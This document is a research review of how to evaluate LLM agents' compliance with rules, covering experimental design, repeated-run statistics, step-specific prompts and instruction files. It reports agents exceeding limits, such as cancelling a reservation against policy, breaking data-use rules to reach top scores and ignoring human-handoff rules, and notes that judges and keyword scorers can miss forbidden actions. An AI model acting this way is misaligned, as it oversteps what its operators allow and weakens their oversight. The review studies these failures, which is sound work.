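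Extra steps can matter even without refusals. Zhang's review *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) describes web agents whose gains from learned skills could disappear when the plain agent was given trimmed web pages and 15 steps instead of 10. But Zhang argues, correctly, that extra computation is a confound only for some questions. If a company wants to know whether to install a product as it comes, the extra calls are part of the product. If it wants the best use of a fixed compute budget, the experimenter must cap computation in advance, because how much each agent uses is partly a result of the treatment.

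The structure may also remove tools. If the software hides the refund function until the agent has offered store credit, the agent can't issue a premature refund, regardless of what it has read. Comparing this agent with one that has every tool would attribute an effect of access control to the rules. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) remove tools deliberately and identify the tests where the design determines the results and those where the results depend on the model's behaviour. They also report that their versions differed in prompt priority and the number of model calls.

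### Tuning, disclosure and scoring

Researchers who spend months building a framework have probably spent less time on the prompt they compare it with, and the wording of that prompt can matter a lot. In the simulated delegation tasks in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026), agents given a brief statement of a rule broke it in 27 of 384 episodes, while agents given a detailed statement never did. A fair experiment revises the prompt and the framework the same number of times on the same practice tasks, then freezes both and tests them on new tasks.

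The new tasks are essential because part of the gain from tuning is specific to the tasks used for tuning. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, using flights from 2006 to check their progress. On flights from 2007, the improved programs kept only a third of their gain over the original.

Telling an agent that a check exists may change its behaviour even if the check never acts. In a second experiment by Abdullah X, software capped each agent's request for computing power at 30 units, and telling agents the cap raised the number of requests for exactly 30 from 2 to 16 out of 256. An experiment can separate the effect of a check from the effect of knowing about it by varying the two independently. Abdullah X proposes such a design and acknowledges that the prompts and guards in the main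 experiment came with different information.

The choice of scorer can reverse a conclusion. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 episodes on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, and scored them in several ways. A model acting as judge gave the same verdict on a second reading 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with an answer key, in only 56.2% of episodes. In one episode, the agent cancelled a flight reservation against policy, but the conversation ended politely and the judge passed it.

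Human annotators confirmed 11 such forbidden changes. The judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on what else it had to read, and a stronger judge passed 6. When given the policy document, the stronger judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct episodes. A short program also caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one had occurred, although it had part of the answer key. An experiment that used a judge like the first one could show no benefit from a runtime check even if the check worked perfectly.

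Scoring with code has its own problems. If the scorer and the runtime check search for the same forbidden word, the agent with the check always gets full marks, even when it has done the forbidden thing under another name. It is better to score the final state with separate code and have people who don't know which agent produced what review a sample. Answer keys need checking too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in an earlier version of the benchmark because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

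### Seven versions of the agent

The following design changes one thing at a time. Every version has the same tools, step limit and running notes. Each receives its rules in a labelled user message, because some models accept a system message only at the start. All versions from the tuned prompt onwards use the same wording for the rules.

| Version | What the agent receives | Compare with | What the comparison isolates |
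|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | The task alone | | |
| Static | All rules and facts at the start | No rules | Having the information |
| Tuned static | The same content, revised with as much effort as the external structure received | Static | Effort spent on wording |
| Repeated | All the rules again just before each step, replacing the previous copy | Tuned static | Timing and position |
| Scripted | Only the current step's rules, inserted at the same point by a plain script | Repeated | Selecting the rules |
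| Stored | The same step-specific text, fetched from a persistent store | Scripted | The store itself |
| Checked | The tuned static prompt, plus a runtime check | Tuned static | The check |

In a single session, the scripted and stored agents should perform equally well, since the model receives identical text. A gap would mean that a lookup had failed or that the experiment was too noisy. The store can help only over several sessions, when rules change or the agent records what it has learned. The comparison then tests whether the store keeps itself as up to date as a person would keep the script.

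Two of the comparisons still change two things at once. A script that picks five rules out of 80 shortens the list and also shows the model which rules matter now. Giving another agent all 80 rules, with those five marked, would separate the two effects. The check combines a refusal with a second attempt, and Kang and colleagues' self-review can help separate those. It also helps to run the check silently alongside every other version and record what it would have refused. If the checked agent attempts as many violations as the tuned static agent but fewer take effect, the check is blocking the model's mistakes. If it attempts fewer, the refusals, or knowing about the check, have changed the model's behaviour.

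The whole experiment then needs repeating on several models, both weak and strong, because an effect in one model may be absent in another. The tasks must also be hard enough that the strongest model sometimes fails, because if a model already follows nearly every rule, no version can do much better.

### Measuring repeated runs

Studies should always report the standard deviation beside the mean, because the standard deviation can be low when an agent is consistently bad, or when it averages 9.8 out of 10 and has little room to vary.

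A shop worries about worst cases, but the lowest score in an experiment tends to fall as the number of runs grows. If scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five runs is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 50 is about 2.2 below. An agent can therefore look worse just because it had more runs. Comparing the share of runs that score below a fixed threshold avoids this problem.

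The best run can be equally misleading. Ten of the 312 runs in the main part of Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's study broke the rules about which data an agent could use, and those ten included the seven highest scores. An average that ignores compliance would give the agent credit for scores from runs that broke the rules.

For tasks that simply pass or fail, researchers also report pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. If the chance of success on task *t* is p_t, then

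pass^k = average over tasks of (p_t)^k

Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, and another always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest.

| | 90% chance on every task | Certain on 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Success on all 8 attempts | 0.9⁸ = 0.43 | 0.90 |
| Success on at least 1 of 8 | over 0.999 | 0.90 |

The first agent is better if somebody can check its work and rerun the failures, and the second is better for unattended work.

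Researchers estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. The standard estimate for a task is the fraction of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If four of five runs succeed, 4 of the 10 possible groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.40. Cubing the observed success rate of 0.8 gives 0.51, but this shortcut overestimates pass^3 on average.

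Real agents fall between the two in the table. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software bugs. One combination of model and harness fixed 34.4% of bugs on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. If every bug had been equally hard, the last figure would have been about 0.5%. So the agent fixed some bugs reliably and many others only some of the time.

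On 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, with the company's policy in the system prompt, Kang and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 succeeded four times out of four on 46% of tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 48% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 72%. Stronger models have since come out. Adding a verifier raised Gemini's figure to 60% while its average success stayed flat, so an experiment that reported only the mean would have missed the improvement.

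Rabanser and colleagues use a related measure, outcome consistency, which averages (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the observed success rate. A task that the agent always passes or always fails scores 1, and one that it passes half the time scores 0. By this formula, the agent with a 90% chance on every task has a true consistency of 0.64, and the other agent has 1. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and found low outcome consistency in all 15 models. If anything, five runs overstate consistency. A task that the agent has a 50% chance of passing will score 0.2 on average when run five times, rather than 0, because an odd number of runs can't split evenly and small samples are often lopsided. Versions compared on this measure therefore need equal numbers of runs.

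### How many runs

The usual target is 80% power, meaning that if the effect is as large as assumed, four in five experiments will produce a statistically significant result at the 5% level. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a practical guide, advises doing a power calculation before running anything.

To detect a difference between two means of d standard deviations, the number of runs per version is roughly

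n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. The difference that Guan and colleagues reported was 0.46 standard deviations, which gives 15.7 / 0.21, or about 75 runs. Their five runs had roughly a 10% chance of detecting an effect of that size. With so few runs, a difference must reach about 1.46 standard deviations to count as significant, so any experiment that did get a significant result would have overstated the true effect at least threefold.

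A change in spread needs a different formula, based on the logarithm of the ratio of the two variances:

n = 1 + 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln ratio)²

Halving the standard deviation divides the variance by four, and ln 4 is 1.39, so n is about 17. An exact F-test needs one or two more runs. With five runs per version, the test would detect a true halving only 21% of the time. The F-test also depends heavily on scores being normally distributed, and scores from an agent that occasionally fails disastrously won't be. The Brown–Forsythe test, which uses distances from the median, is safer.

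| Question | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| Does the structure halve the spread? | 17 |
| Does it shift the mean by 0.46 standard deviations? | 75 |
| The same, with a stricter threshold to allow for six comparisons | 115 |
| Does a shift of 0.46 disappear in another model? | 149 |
| Does it shrink by half in another model? | 594 |

The third row adjusts for the six comparisons in the design above. If each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be roughly a one in four chance of at least one. The last two rows need more runs because they compare two differences, each with its own noise. They are also the ones relevant to whether better models make external structures unnecessary. Seven versions on four models at 75 runs each is 2,100 runs, which is a lot for one team but not unreasonable for short tasks.

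Published results suggest these numbers are realistic. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran each of six agent–model pairings 52 times on their flight-delay task. Repeated runs of the same pairing typically differed more than the pairings did from each other. A comparison using three runs of each would have picked the weaker pairing 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that telling the agents apart would take 39 to 113 runs of each.

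Large benchmarks need fewer repetitions because each run averages over many tasks. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, each run covered all 500 bugs. The overall score typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between runs, so detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

What counts as a run depends on which steps are random. If a model writes the contents of a knowledge graph, another attempt might produce a better or worse graph. Fifty runs with one graph evaluate only that graph, so judging the method requires building several. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) calculates how many complete repetitions are needed to detect gains from methods in which agents improve their own harness. Detecting the median gain reported in nine papers, 3.4 percentage points, would take 5 to 23 repetitions of each method, depending on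 the benchmark. Detecting a gain of 1.2 points would take 33 to 181.

The simplest way to reduce the number of runs needed is to test all versions on the same tasks, which removes differences in task difficulty from the comparison. Reusing recorded runs can reduce the number much further. *Done, But Still Working* (2026), a study of when coding agents should stop, found that applying different stopping rules to the same recordings was equivalent to using 6.5 to 16.5 times as many tasks. A runtime check can be tested similarly by replaying old runs through it and counting what it would have blocked. The recordings can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, so that part still needs live runs.

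Pairing doesn't remove the randomness within each task, as Zhang points out. Suppose two versions both have a 50% chance of passing each task, and we run each version once per task. On average, a quarter of tasks will go from fail to pass and another quarter from pass to fail, although the versions are equally reliable. A report that the new version "fixed" 25% of tasks would be true but wouldn't show that it was better. To detect a difference, we need to check whether one kind of change clearly outnumbers the other.

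### Zero observed violations

A count of zero has a margin of error like any other count. The agents with the detailed prompt in Abdullah X's experiment broke the rule in 0 of 384 episodes. If the true violation rate were 0.5%, the chance of seeing none in 384 independent episodes would be 0.995³⁸⁴, or about 15%, so the result doesn't rule that rate out. The upper end of the 95% interval by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, is

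z² / (n + z²) = 3.84 / 387.84 ≈ 0.99%

where z is 1.96. A shop with 10,000 similar complaints a month could therefore have up to about 99 violations a month without contradicting the experiment. Getting the bound below 0.1% would take more than 3,800 episodes without a violation.

Even 0.99% may be too low, because the 384 episodes were 96 scenarios run on four models. If a scenario that is easy for one model tends to be easy for all of them, the episodes aren't independent. In the extreme case, they carry no more information than 96 independent episodes, and the bound rises to almost 4%. Either bound applies only to situations like the ones tested.

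A runtime check doesn't need this kind of bound for the exact condition in its code, because anyone can read that condition. The rate of violations outside it still has to be estimated from a sample.

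## Does it help to show the model only the rules for the current step?

Showing the model only the current step's rules sometimes helps. Models follow each rule less reliably when they must follow many at once, so showing fewer should improve compliance. But a model can't follow a rule that the software failed to fetch, and recent models already follow some short lists of rules almost perfectly. In direct comparisons, weaker models gained a lot from step-specific prompts, while stronger models gained little on average, except where the design also took tools away. A prompt that repeats the right rules just before the agent acts can probably provide much of the same benefit.

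### How software builds the prompt

Suppose a customer of the online shop writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The software does roughly the following:

1. It identifies the step, either from its own record of the conversation or by asking a model to classify the message. Here the step is a refund request.
2. It queries the store for the rules on refunds, plus any that apply everywhere, such as rules on tone.
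3. It ranks the results, drops the weakest and inserts the rest into the prompt with the customer's message.
4. It calls the model, which writes a reply or requests a tool.
5. It records what happened, such as "credit offered and declined", and starts again, because the new situation may call for different rules.

Designs differ most in how they choose which rules to show. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) represents each customer-service procedure as a graph. Every node contains one task, the tools for it and the conditions for moving on. When a tool returns a result, ordinary code evaluates a condition such as `riskLevel == 'acceptable'` and picks the next node, whose instructions and tools replace the previous ones. This is dependable, but somebody has to map the whole procedure in advance.

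Parlant, an open-source framework for customer-service agents, uses a model to choose which rules to show. Its developers, Karov, Zohar and Marcovitz (2025), describe it in *Attentive Reasoning Queries*. Each rule has the form "When X, then Y", and a model scores from 1 to 10 how strongly the rule applies at that moment. Rules that score 6 or more go into the prompt.

Parlant's selector has to judge whether a rule's "when" part matches, whether the rule calls for a single act, and whether the agent has already performed that act. For example, two rules might both begin "when the customer is ordering a pizza". The one offering a two-for-one deal should lapse once the agent has made the offer, but the one against ever recommending pineapple should hold for the whole order. Tool results can bring in more rules (if a lookup places the customer in Europe, a rule about metric units may apply),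 so Parlant alternates between choosing rules and calling tools.

### Why fewer rules might help

The best evidence on current models is about the number of rules. In Eliav's experiment, models had to write short essays that followed a list of rules a program could check. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20 and 24% with 40.

The share of perfect essays fell partly because longer lists gave Sonnet 5 more chances to slip, but also because it followed each rule less reliably. If slips were independent, the 10-rule result implies that it followed each rule about 99.4% of the time. At that rate, 77% of the 40-rule essays would have been perfect. Only 24% were, which implies a rate of about 96.5% per rule. If anything, this comparison understates the drop in the per-rule rate, because the hardest rules, such as a required word count, made up half of the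 10-rule list but only an eighth of the 40-rule list.

However, every rule in that experiment applied to every essay, and the rules made each other harder to follow, because the model had to include one set of words and avoid another within a fixed length. At any given moment, most of the shop's rules don't apply. For example, a rule about gift cards doesn't apply to a cracked kettle. Removing these inapplicable rules helps only if the model does worse when they are present.

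*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) came closer to testing this. GPT-4o mini received a list of rules for replacing one word with another and applied them to meaningless text, so only one rule mattered for each replacement. Across 642,430 replacements, its accuracy stayed at 95% or above with lists of up to 37 or 38 rules. When every word needed replacing, the limit was only 18 or 19. Longer lists therefore lowered accuracy even though the model needed only one rule at a time, and so did having to use the list more often. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and newer models may manage much longer lists.

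A rule's position in the list also matters, but the direction of the effect varies. Kutomanov's review of earlier work describes an experiment with up to 500 instructions. When the list had 150 to 200, models broke late instructions noticeably more often than early ones. In another experiment, GPT-4 favoured early items and Llama 3 8B favoured late ones. Position can have little effect in a list of five rules.

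The last possible explanation is the length of the text itself. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems and inserted up to 30,000 irrelevant tokens between the facts and the question. Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems word for word, but its accuracy at solving them fell by 24.2%. Even when the researchers masked the irrelevant tokens so that the model could not attend to them, Llama and another small model, Mistral 7B, lost between 8 and 50 percentage points at the longest setting, depending on the task. Longer text can therefore reduce accuracy even when the model can find the relevant parts.

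Larger models' scores fell less. With blank space as the filler, GPT-4o never lost more than 8.5 points on any task, and Gemini 2.0 improved at mathematics. The figures for Claude are hard to use because the table prints identical numbers for two unrelated tasks. Eliav tested newer models only on finding facts in a long invented encyclopedia, which is an easier test. All five models answered at least 98% of questions correctly up to 64,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, Sonnet 5 answered 67% to 87% correctly, depending on how the text was laid out, and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered at least 93% correctly.

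Shortening the prompt is unlikely to be the main reason to show the model only the current step's rules, because the rules are often a small part of what it reads, as they were in Guan and colleagues' experiment.

Showing only the rules for the current step could hardly help much on tasks where agents already follow the rules almost every time. *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports 280 runs in which two versions of GPT-5.6 had rules against using a certain tool, and neither version used it in any run. The true rate of violations could still be a few per cent, since each group had only 56 or 84 runs.

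### The price of a missed rule

Selection adds a way to fail that a static prompt doesn't have. Let r be the probability that the software retrieves the rule the agent needs. Let c_few be the probability that the model follows the rule when it appears among a few others, and c_all the probability when the prompt contains every rule. If the agent always breaks a rule it hasn't seen, selection wins when

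r × c_few > c_all

As a hypothetical example, say the model follows a rule 97% of the time when it sees 5 rules and 85% of the time when it sees 60. Selection is then more reliable if r is above 0.85 / 0.97, or about 0.88. Software that misses one needed rule in eight would cancel out the benefit.

An agent sometimes does the right thing without being told. If it does so with probability c_none, the left side becomes r × c_few + (1 − r) × c_none, and the break-even point is

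r = (c_all − c_none) / (c_few − c_none)

| Compliance with all 60 rules (invented) | Compliance with 5 rules (invented) | Break-even r if the agent always breaks an unseen rule | Break-even r if it complies half the time anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The better a model copes with the full list of rules, the more accurate retrieval has to be for selection to help. Selection is riskiest for arbitrary rules that no model would guess. Leaving out "be polite" does little harm, but a model that isn't shown "no refund before a credit has been offered" may give a refund too early.

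A developer can reduce the risk by fetching more rules than seem necessary. If fetching 5 rules gives r = 0.90 and compliance of 0.97, while fetching 15 gives r = 0.98 and compliance of 0.95, then fetching 15 raises the product of the two from 0.87 to 0.93. The best number to fetch is the one that maximises this product, and it will often be more than the minimum.

Reliability also depends on whether the software misses rules at random. Suppose r is 0.90 because the software always finds the rule for nine complaints in ten and never finds it for the tenth. Average compliance is then 0.90 × 0.97, or 0.87, barely better than the static prompt's 0.85. But pass^8, the chance of complying on all eight attempts, is 0.90 × 0.97⁸, or 0.71. For the static prompt it is 0.85⁸, or 0.27, if its lapses are random. Selection could therefore make an agent much more consistent while hardly changing its average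 compliance. If the software misses rules at random, pass^8 is only 0.873⁸, or 0.34.

Agents may rarely look up rules unless they are reminded to. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four coding agents on open-source projects that have policies on contributions made with AI. Without a reminder, the agents opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs, and 242 of their 248 violations came in runs where they never opened it. If the model has to decide for itself when to check a store, r could therefore be close to zero.

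Agents may search better when they can't finish the task without the documents. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) has agents resolve 668 customer-support tickets using a company's documents and internal chats. Agents that explored the files with read-only commands did better than agents that relied on a search index. A support agent that doesn't know the return period has a reason to look it up, but a coding agent can write its patch without checking whether the project has a policy on AI.

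### Comparing static and step-specific prompts

Balaji and colleagues ran one of the most direct comparisons, using their benchmark JourneyBench. It has 703 simulated conversations in online retail, loan applications and telecommunications, with GPT-4o playing the customer. The static agent received the whole procedure in one prompt, with the branches written as if–then statements, while the other agent received one node of the procedure's graph at a time.

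A conversation scores 0 if the agent skips a required tool call, makes an extra one or makes calls in the wrong order. Otherwise, the score is the share of tool inputs that the agent filled in correctly. In some conversations everything works, in others a tool fails, and in the rest the customer lacks a piece of information. Each cell below gives the average score with the static prompt, then with the step-specific prompt.

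| Model | Everything works | A tool fails | Information is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.871 → 0.873 | 0.511 → 0.857 | 0.309 → 0.530 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.720 → 0.718 | 0.326 → 0.816 | 0.263 → 0.414 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.234 → 0.504 | 0.285 → 0.776 | 0.240 → 0.453 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.237 → 0.311 | 0.264 → 0.345 | 0.256 → 0.332 |

The step-specific prompt helped the two GPT models only in conversations where something went wrong and the procedure required the agent to stop. It made no difference when everything worked.

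The two agents were given much the same procedure, but they differed in more than the text they saw. The static agent had every tool available throughout and had to keep track of its own place in the procedure. For the other agent, software tracked its place, evaluated the conditions and supplied only the current node's tools.

In one of the paper's examples, a tool for verifying the customer's identity fails, and the customer asks the agent to check for a service outage in the meantime. The static agent checks, which breaks the procedure. The step-specific agent replies that it has no tool for this, so it couldn't have broken the rule whichever rules it had been shown. The missing tools also help explain why GPT-4o mini scored higher when a tool failed (0.816) than when everything worked (0.718). After a failure, the correct sequence of calls is shorter, and an agent without further tools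 has little chance to make extra calls.

JourneyBench is therefore good evidence that the graph, tracking and restricted tools help as a package, but weak evidence that showing the model less text helps. For the GPT models in ordinary conversations, the results suggest no benefit. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score doubled in those conversations, but the design doesn't separate the effects of shorter text, fewer tools and tracking. The tables also don't report variation between repeated runs.

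*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a task that involved no tools. A model read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and listed which rules of a policy the chatbot had broken. In one version, the model received the whole policy; in the other, it judged one rule per call, with the relevant parts of the policy already organised for it. The scores below are out of 100 and average how often the model's list matched the correct one at four levels of strictness. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B was built for this kind of checking.

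| Type of policy | Average number of rules | GPT-5.5, whole policy → one rule at a time | GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, whole policy → one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 16 | 70.7 → 64.5 | 56.8 → 65.3 |
| Rules with exceptions and conditions | 29 | 56.8 → 69.9 | 12.1 → 64.7 |
| The same structure in invented vocabulary | 33 | 32.9 → 32.1 | 2.1 → 27.2 |
| Average | | 54.2 → 55.5 | 23.6 → 52.4 |

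The specialised model improved greatly, while GPT-5.5 barely changed on average and did worse on independent rules. The software never missed a rule because someone had organised the context in advance. A real retrieval system would probably do less well. Judging one rule at a time took many more calls. GPT-5.5 refused to answer 7.9% of cases when given the whole policy and 2.1% when given single rules. The scores leave out refusals, so the two setups are scored on slightly different conversations.

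GPT-5.5 gained 13 points on rules with exceptions, although its average stayed flat. When given the whole policy, the model had to notice that a later clause waived an earlier one. The organised context in the other version may have spared it that search. A knowledge graph can link a rule to its exceptions in the same way, but it would be worth first trying a static prompt with each exception written directly beneath its rule.

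### Could a better prompt do the same?

If selecting rules works because it shows the model the right rule at the right time, repeating the rules should work too. Kutomanov's review describes an experiment in which models answered questions about images over as many as 20 turns and were given rules about the form of their answers along the way. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised the share they followed by 22.3 percentage points on average. The gain came from timing and position, since repetition made the prompt longer and left no rules out. The models were from 2024, but the review also describes a 2026 study in which repeating the instruction at the end often brought compliance back to 90–100%.

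A developer can also keep the full list of rules in the system prompt and repeat only the relevant ones. Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy*, did this on τ-bench, the predecessor of the τ²-bench customer-service benchmark. Before the agent, GPT-4o, responded to a message, a separate model call wrote a checklist of the company rules that applied to that message. The software attached this checklist to the message, along with the customer's earlier requests and a short list of suitable tools.

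The average success rate rose only slightly, from 51.4% for GPT-4o with ordinary tool calling to 52.8%. The rate of success on all five attempts rose much more, by 12.7 points according to the abstract and by 10 according to a later passage. The agent became more consistent but not much better on average, as Guan and colleagues reported for their governed agent. Mishra and colleagues also added tool suggestions and reminders of earlier requests, so the gain can't all be credited to the checklist. None of it came from shorter text, because the agent read more than before.

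Keeping the full policy also makes a missed rule less costly. If c_marked is compliance with a rule that the checklist repeats, overall compliance is

r × c_marked + (1 − r) × c_all

This is higher than c_all whenever repeating a rule helps at all, no matter how poor the retrieval is. But a model may treat the checklist as complete and give less attention to everything else, which would make the second term lower than c_all.

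The model can do the repeating itself. Du and colleagues had Mistral 7B recite the relevant facts from a long input, then solve the problem from the recitation alone. On mathematics problems with 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised its accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. The same method added at most 4 points to GPT-4o's score on a different test.

Karov and colleagues tested something similar for rules. Before replying, the model filled in a form with set questions, including which instructions applied. With the form, it passed 90.2% of Parlant's 87 test scenarios, compared with 86.1% when it reasoned freely and 81.5% when it answered immediately. The gap between the form and free reasoning is fewer than four scenarios, so it could easily be noise. All three versions ran within Parlant, so the experiment compared ways of reasoning about the rules rather than ways of storing them.

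None of these techniques needs a persistent store, since a plain script can supply the same rules. So when step-specific prompts help within a single session, it is probably because the model gets only the relevant rules when it needs them, not because the rules are stored persistently.

Another option that needs only a prompt is to ask the model to reason about the rules before it acts. In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) have the agent consult four layers of rules before every consequential action: those for the whole organisation, the workflow, the particular agent and the situation. The agent then proceeds, corrects itself or refers the matter to a person. Bandara and colleagues argue, by analogy with employees who have absorbed their company's norms, that agents behave more consistently when rules are built into their reasoning than when rules are enforced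 from outside.

The analogy seems weak, and Bandara and colleagues concede most of the reasons why. A model doesn't absorb these rules but rereads them each time. It can reach different verdicts on the same action, and a hostile message can persuade it to change its verdict. Their evidence comes from case studies, which are better for showing that the procedure is workable than for measuring how much the reasoning adds.

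Controlled tests of reasoning give mixed results. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) compared agents that reasoned before each command with agents that issued commands directly, on tasks that involved checking and moving files. Reasoning lowered the rate of violations by 11.5 to 26.4 percentage points across all five sizes of the Qwen3 model. The direct agents checked the files more often, so their failures weren't due to a lack of checking. In *SafePyramid*, raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to very high improved its scores by 5.5 points on policies with exceptions and 14.5 points on those with invented vocabulary, but made little difference when the rules were independent. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) found that reasoning can also make models worse at following instructions. In those cases, the models tended to pay less attention to the relevant part of the prompt while writing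 the answer. Reasoning probably helps most when it's hard to work out what a rule requires, and less when the model only has to remember the rule.

Agents sometimes break a rule even when they are shown the right rule at the right time. In a test described in *MetaAct* (2026), software detected when an agent broke a rule, showed it that exact rule and gave it two more attempts. The agent corrected itself 85% to 88% of the time in WebShop, a simulated online store, but only 33% to 35% of the time in SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. These are hard cases, since the agent had already broken the rule once. In the study of coding agents, no agent ever followed the rules that required it to leave a step to a human, even when the prompt quoted the rule, though each agent had only nine or ten valid runs.

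## Do persistent instruction files and skills improve results?

Instruction files have made little measurable difference to how often coding agents succeed. Well-written skills have helped a lot, though on tasks that researchers chose partly because skills helped with them. Most of these experiments compare an agent that has a file with one that doesn't, so they measure how much the information helps, not whether developers should keep it outside the prompt. Storing rules in a file keeps them from being lost when software compresses a long conversation, but putting them in the system prompt usually does too.

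### How files and skills reach the model

The harness usually loads an entire instruction file at the start of a session, but it loads a skill in stages. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure that four coding harnesses share. When a session starts, the harness scans its skill folders and shows the model only the name and a short description of each skill. The model receives the full instructions only after it decides from the description that the skill applies, and it reads any scripts or reference files as it needs them.

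Instruction files and skills fail differently. If the online shop keeps its refund rule in an instruction file, the model always receives the rule but sometimes breaks it, as with a static prompt. The agent may also follow instructions when they aren't needed, such as checking stock levels for a customer who only wants a receipt because the file says to check them before every reply.

Suppose the rule is in a skill described as "processing refunds". A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, and the model never opens the skill because it doesn't connect the message with refunds. Its reply may look competent, because the model has general information about how shops handle damaged goods, but it has none about the credit. The model can also open the wrong skill, or open the right one and follow a mistake in it.

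### Instruction files and success rates

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four models on two sets of Python tasks from real projects. The first, SWE-bench Lite, has 300 tasks from 11 popular projects, none of which has an instruction file written by its developers. The researchers built the second set from 138 tasks in 12 lesser-known projects that do have one. Each agent worked without an instruction file, with one it had generated beforehand, or, in the second set, with the developers' file. A task counted as solved if the agent's code passed all the tests. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

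| Model | Popular projects: no file | Popular: generated file | Lesser-known projects: no file | Lesser-known: generated file | Lesser-known: developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9 | 58.7 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 54.4 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7 | 47.6 | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.1 | 32.4 | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |
| Average | 48.8 | 48.3 | 59.6 | 57.8 | 62.0 |

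Each model attempted each of the 138 tasks once, so each success rate has a standard error of about 4 points. Most of the differences are smaller than that, and neither kind of file had a statistically significant effect. Single attempts also can't show whether a file makes an agent more consistent.

Summaries of this study differ, partly because its versions do. Gloaguen and colleagues write in the abstract of the February 2026 preprint that files "tend to reduce" success, and on their laboratory's website that files "generally reduce" it. But the files written by developers slightly raised average success. In the abstract listed by the ICLR conference, they report "no improvement", which fits the data better.

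The preprint's introduction gives a 4% gain from developers' files and a 3% loss from generated ones, while its results section gives losses of 0.5% and 2% from generated files on the two task sets. These figures are consistent if the introduction gives relative changes on the lesser-known projects (62.0 is 4% more than 59.6) and the results section gives percentage points.

The effect on cost is clearer. Generated files raised the cost of running the agents by 20% on the popular projects and 23% on the others, hence the "over 20%" in the abstracts. Developers' files raised it by 19% on average. The preprint describes this as "at most 19%", but its table shows GPT-5.2's cost rising from $0.38 to $0.54 per task, or 42%.

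The extra cost came largely from agents following the instructions in the files. They ran more tests and read more files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. A developer who wants agents to use uv would consider that a success, but a benchmark that only tests whether the code works doesn't measure it. So the flat success rates don't show that agents ignore instruction files.

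The files also repeated much of what the agents could find elsewhere. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all other documentation from the lesser-known projects, generated files raised success by 2.7% on average across the three models they retested. An instruction file seems to help mainly when it contains something the agent needs and can't easily get from the code.

### Faster, but not more successful

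Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable result in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, which measured time and tokens. They had OpenAI's Codex, running gpt-5.2-codex, recreate 124 small code changes from 10 projects, with and without each project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median time fell from 99 to 70 seconds (28.6%) and the median number of tokens the agent wrote fell by 16.6%. The median total number of tokens, including those the model read, rose by about 1%. They checked 50 of the outputs to make sure they were real attempts, but didn't test whether the code was correct.

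Both studies can be right, because an agent can finish sooner without succeeding more often. The tasks also differed. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of at most 100 lines, from projects whose instruction files described the architecture and coding conventions. For changes this small, finding where to edit may be much of the work.

Some findings still conflict. Gloaguen and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 took more steps and used more reasoning tokens when it had an instruction file. The most likely explanation is that the effect depends on what the file tells the agent to do.

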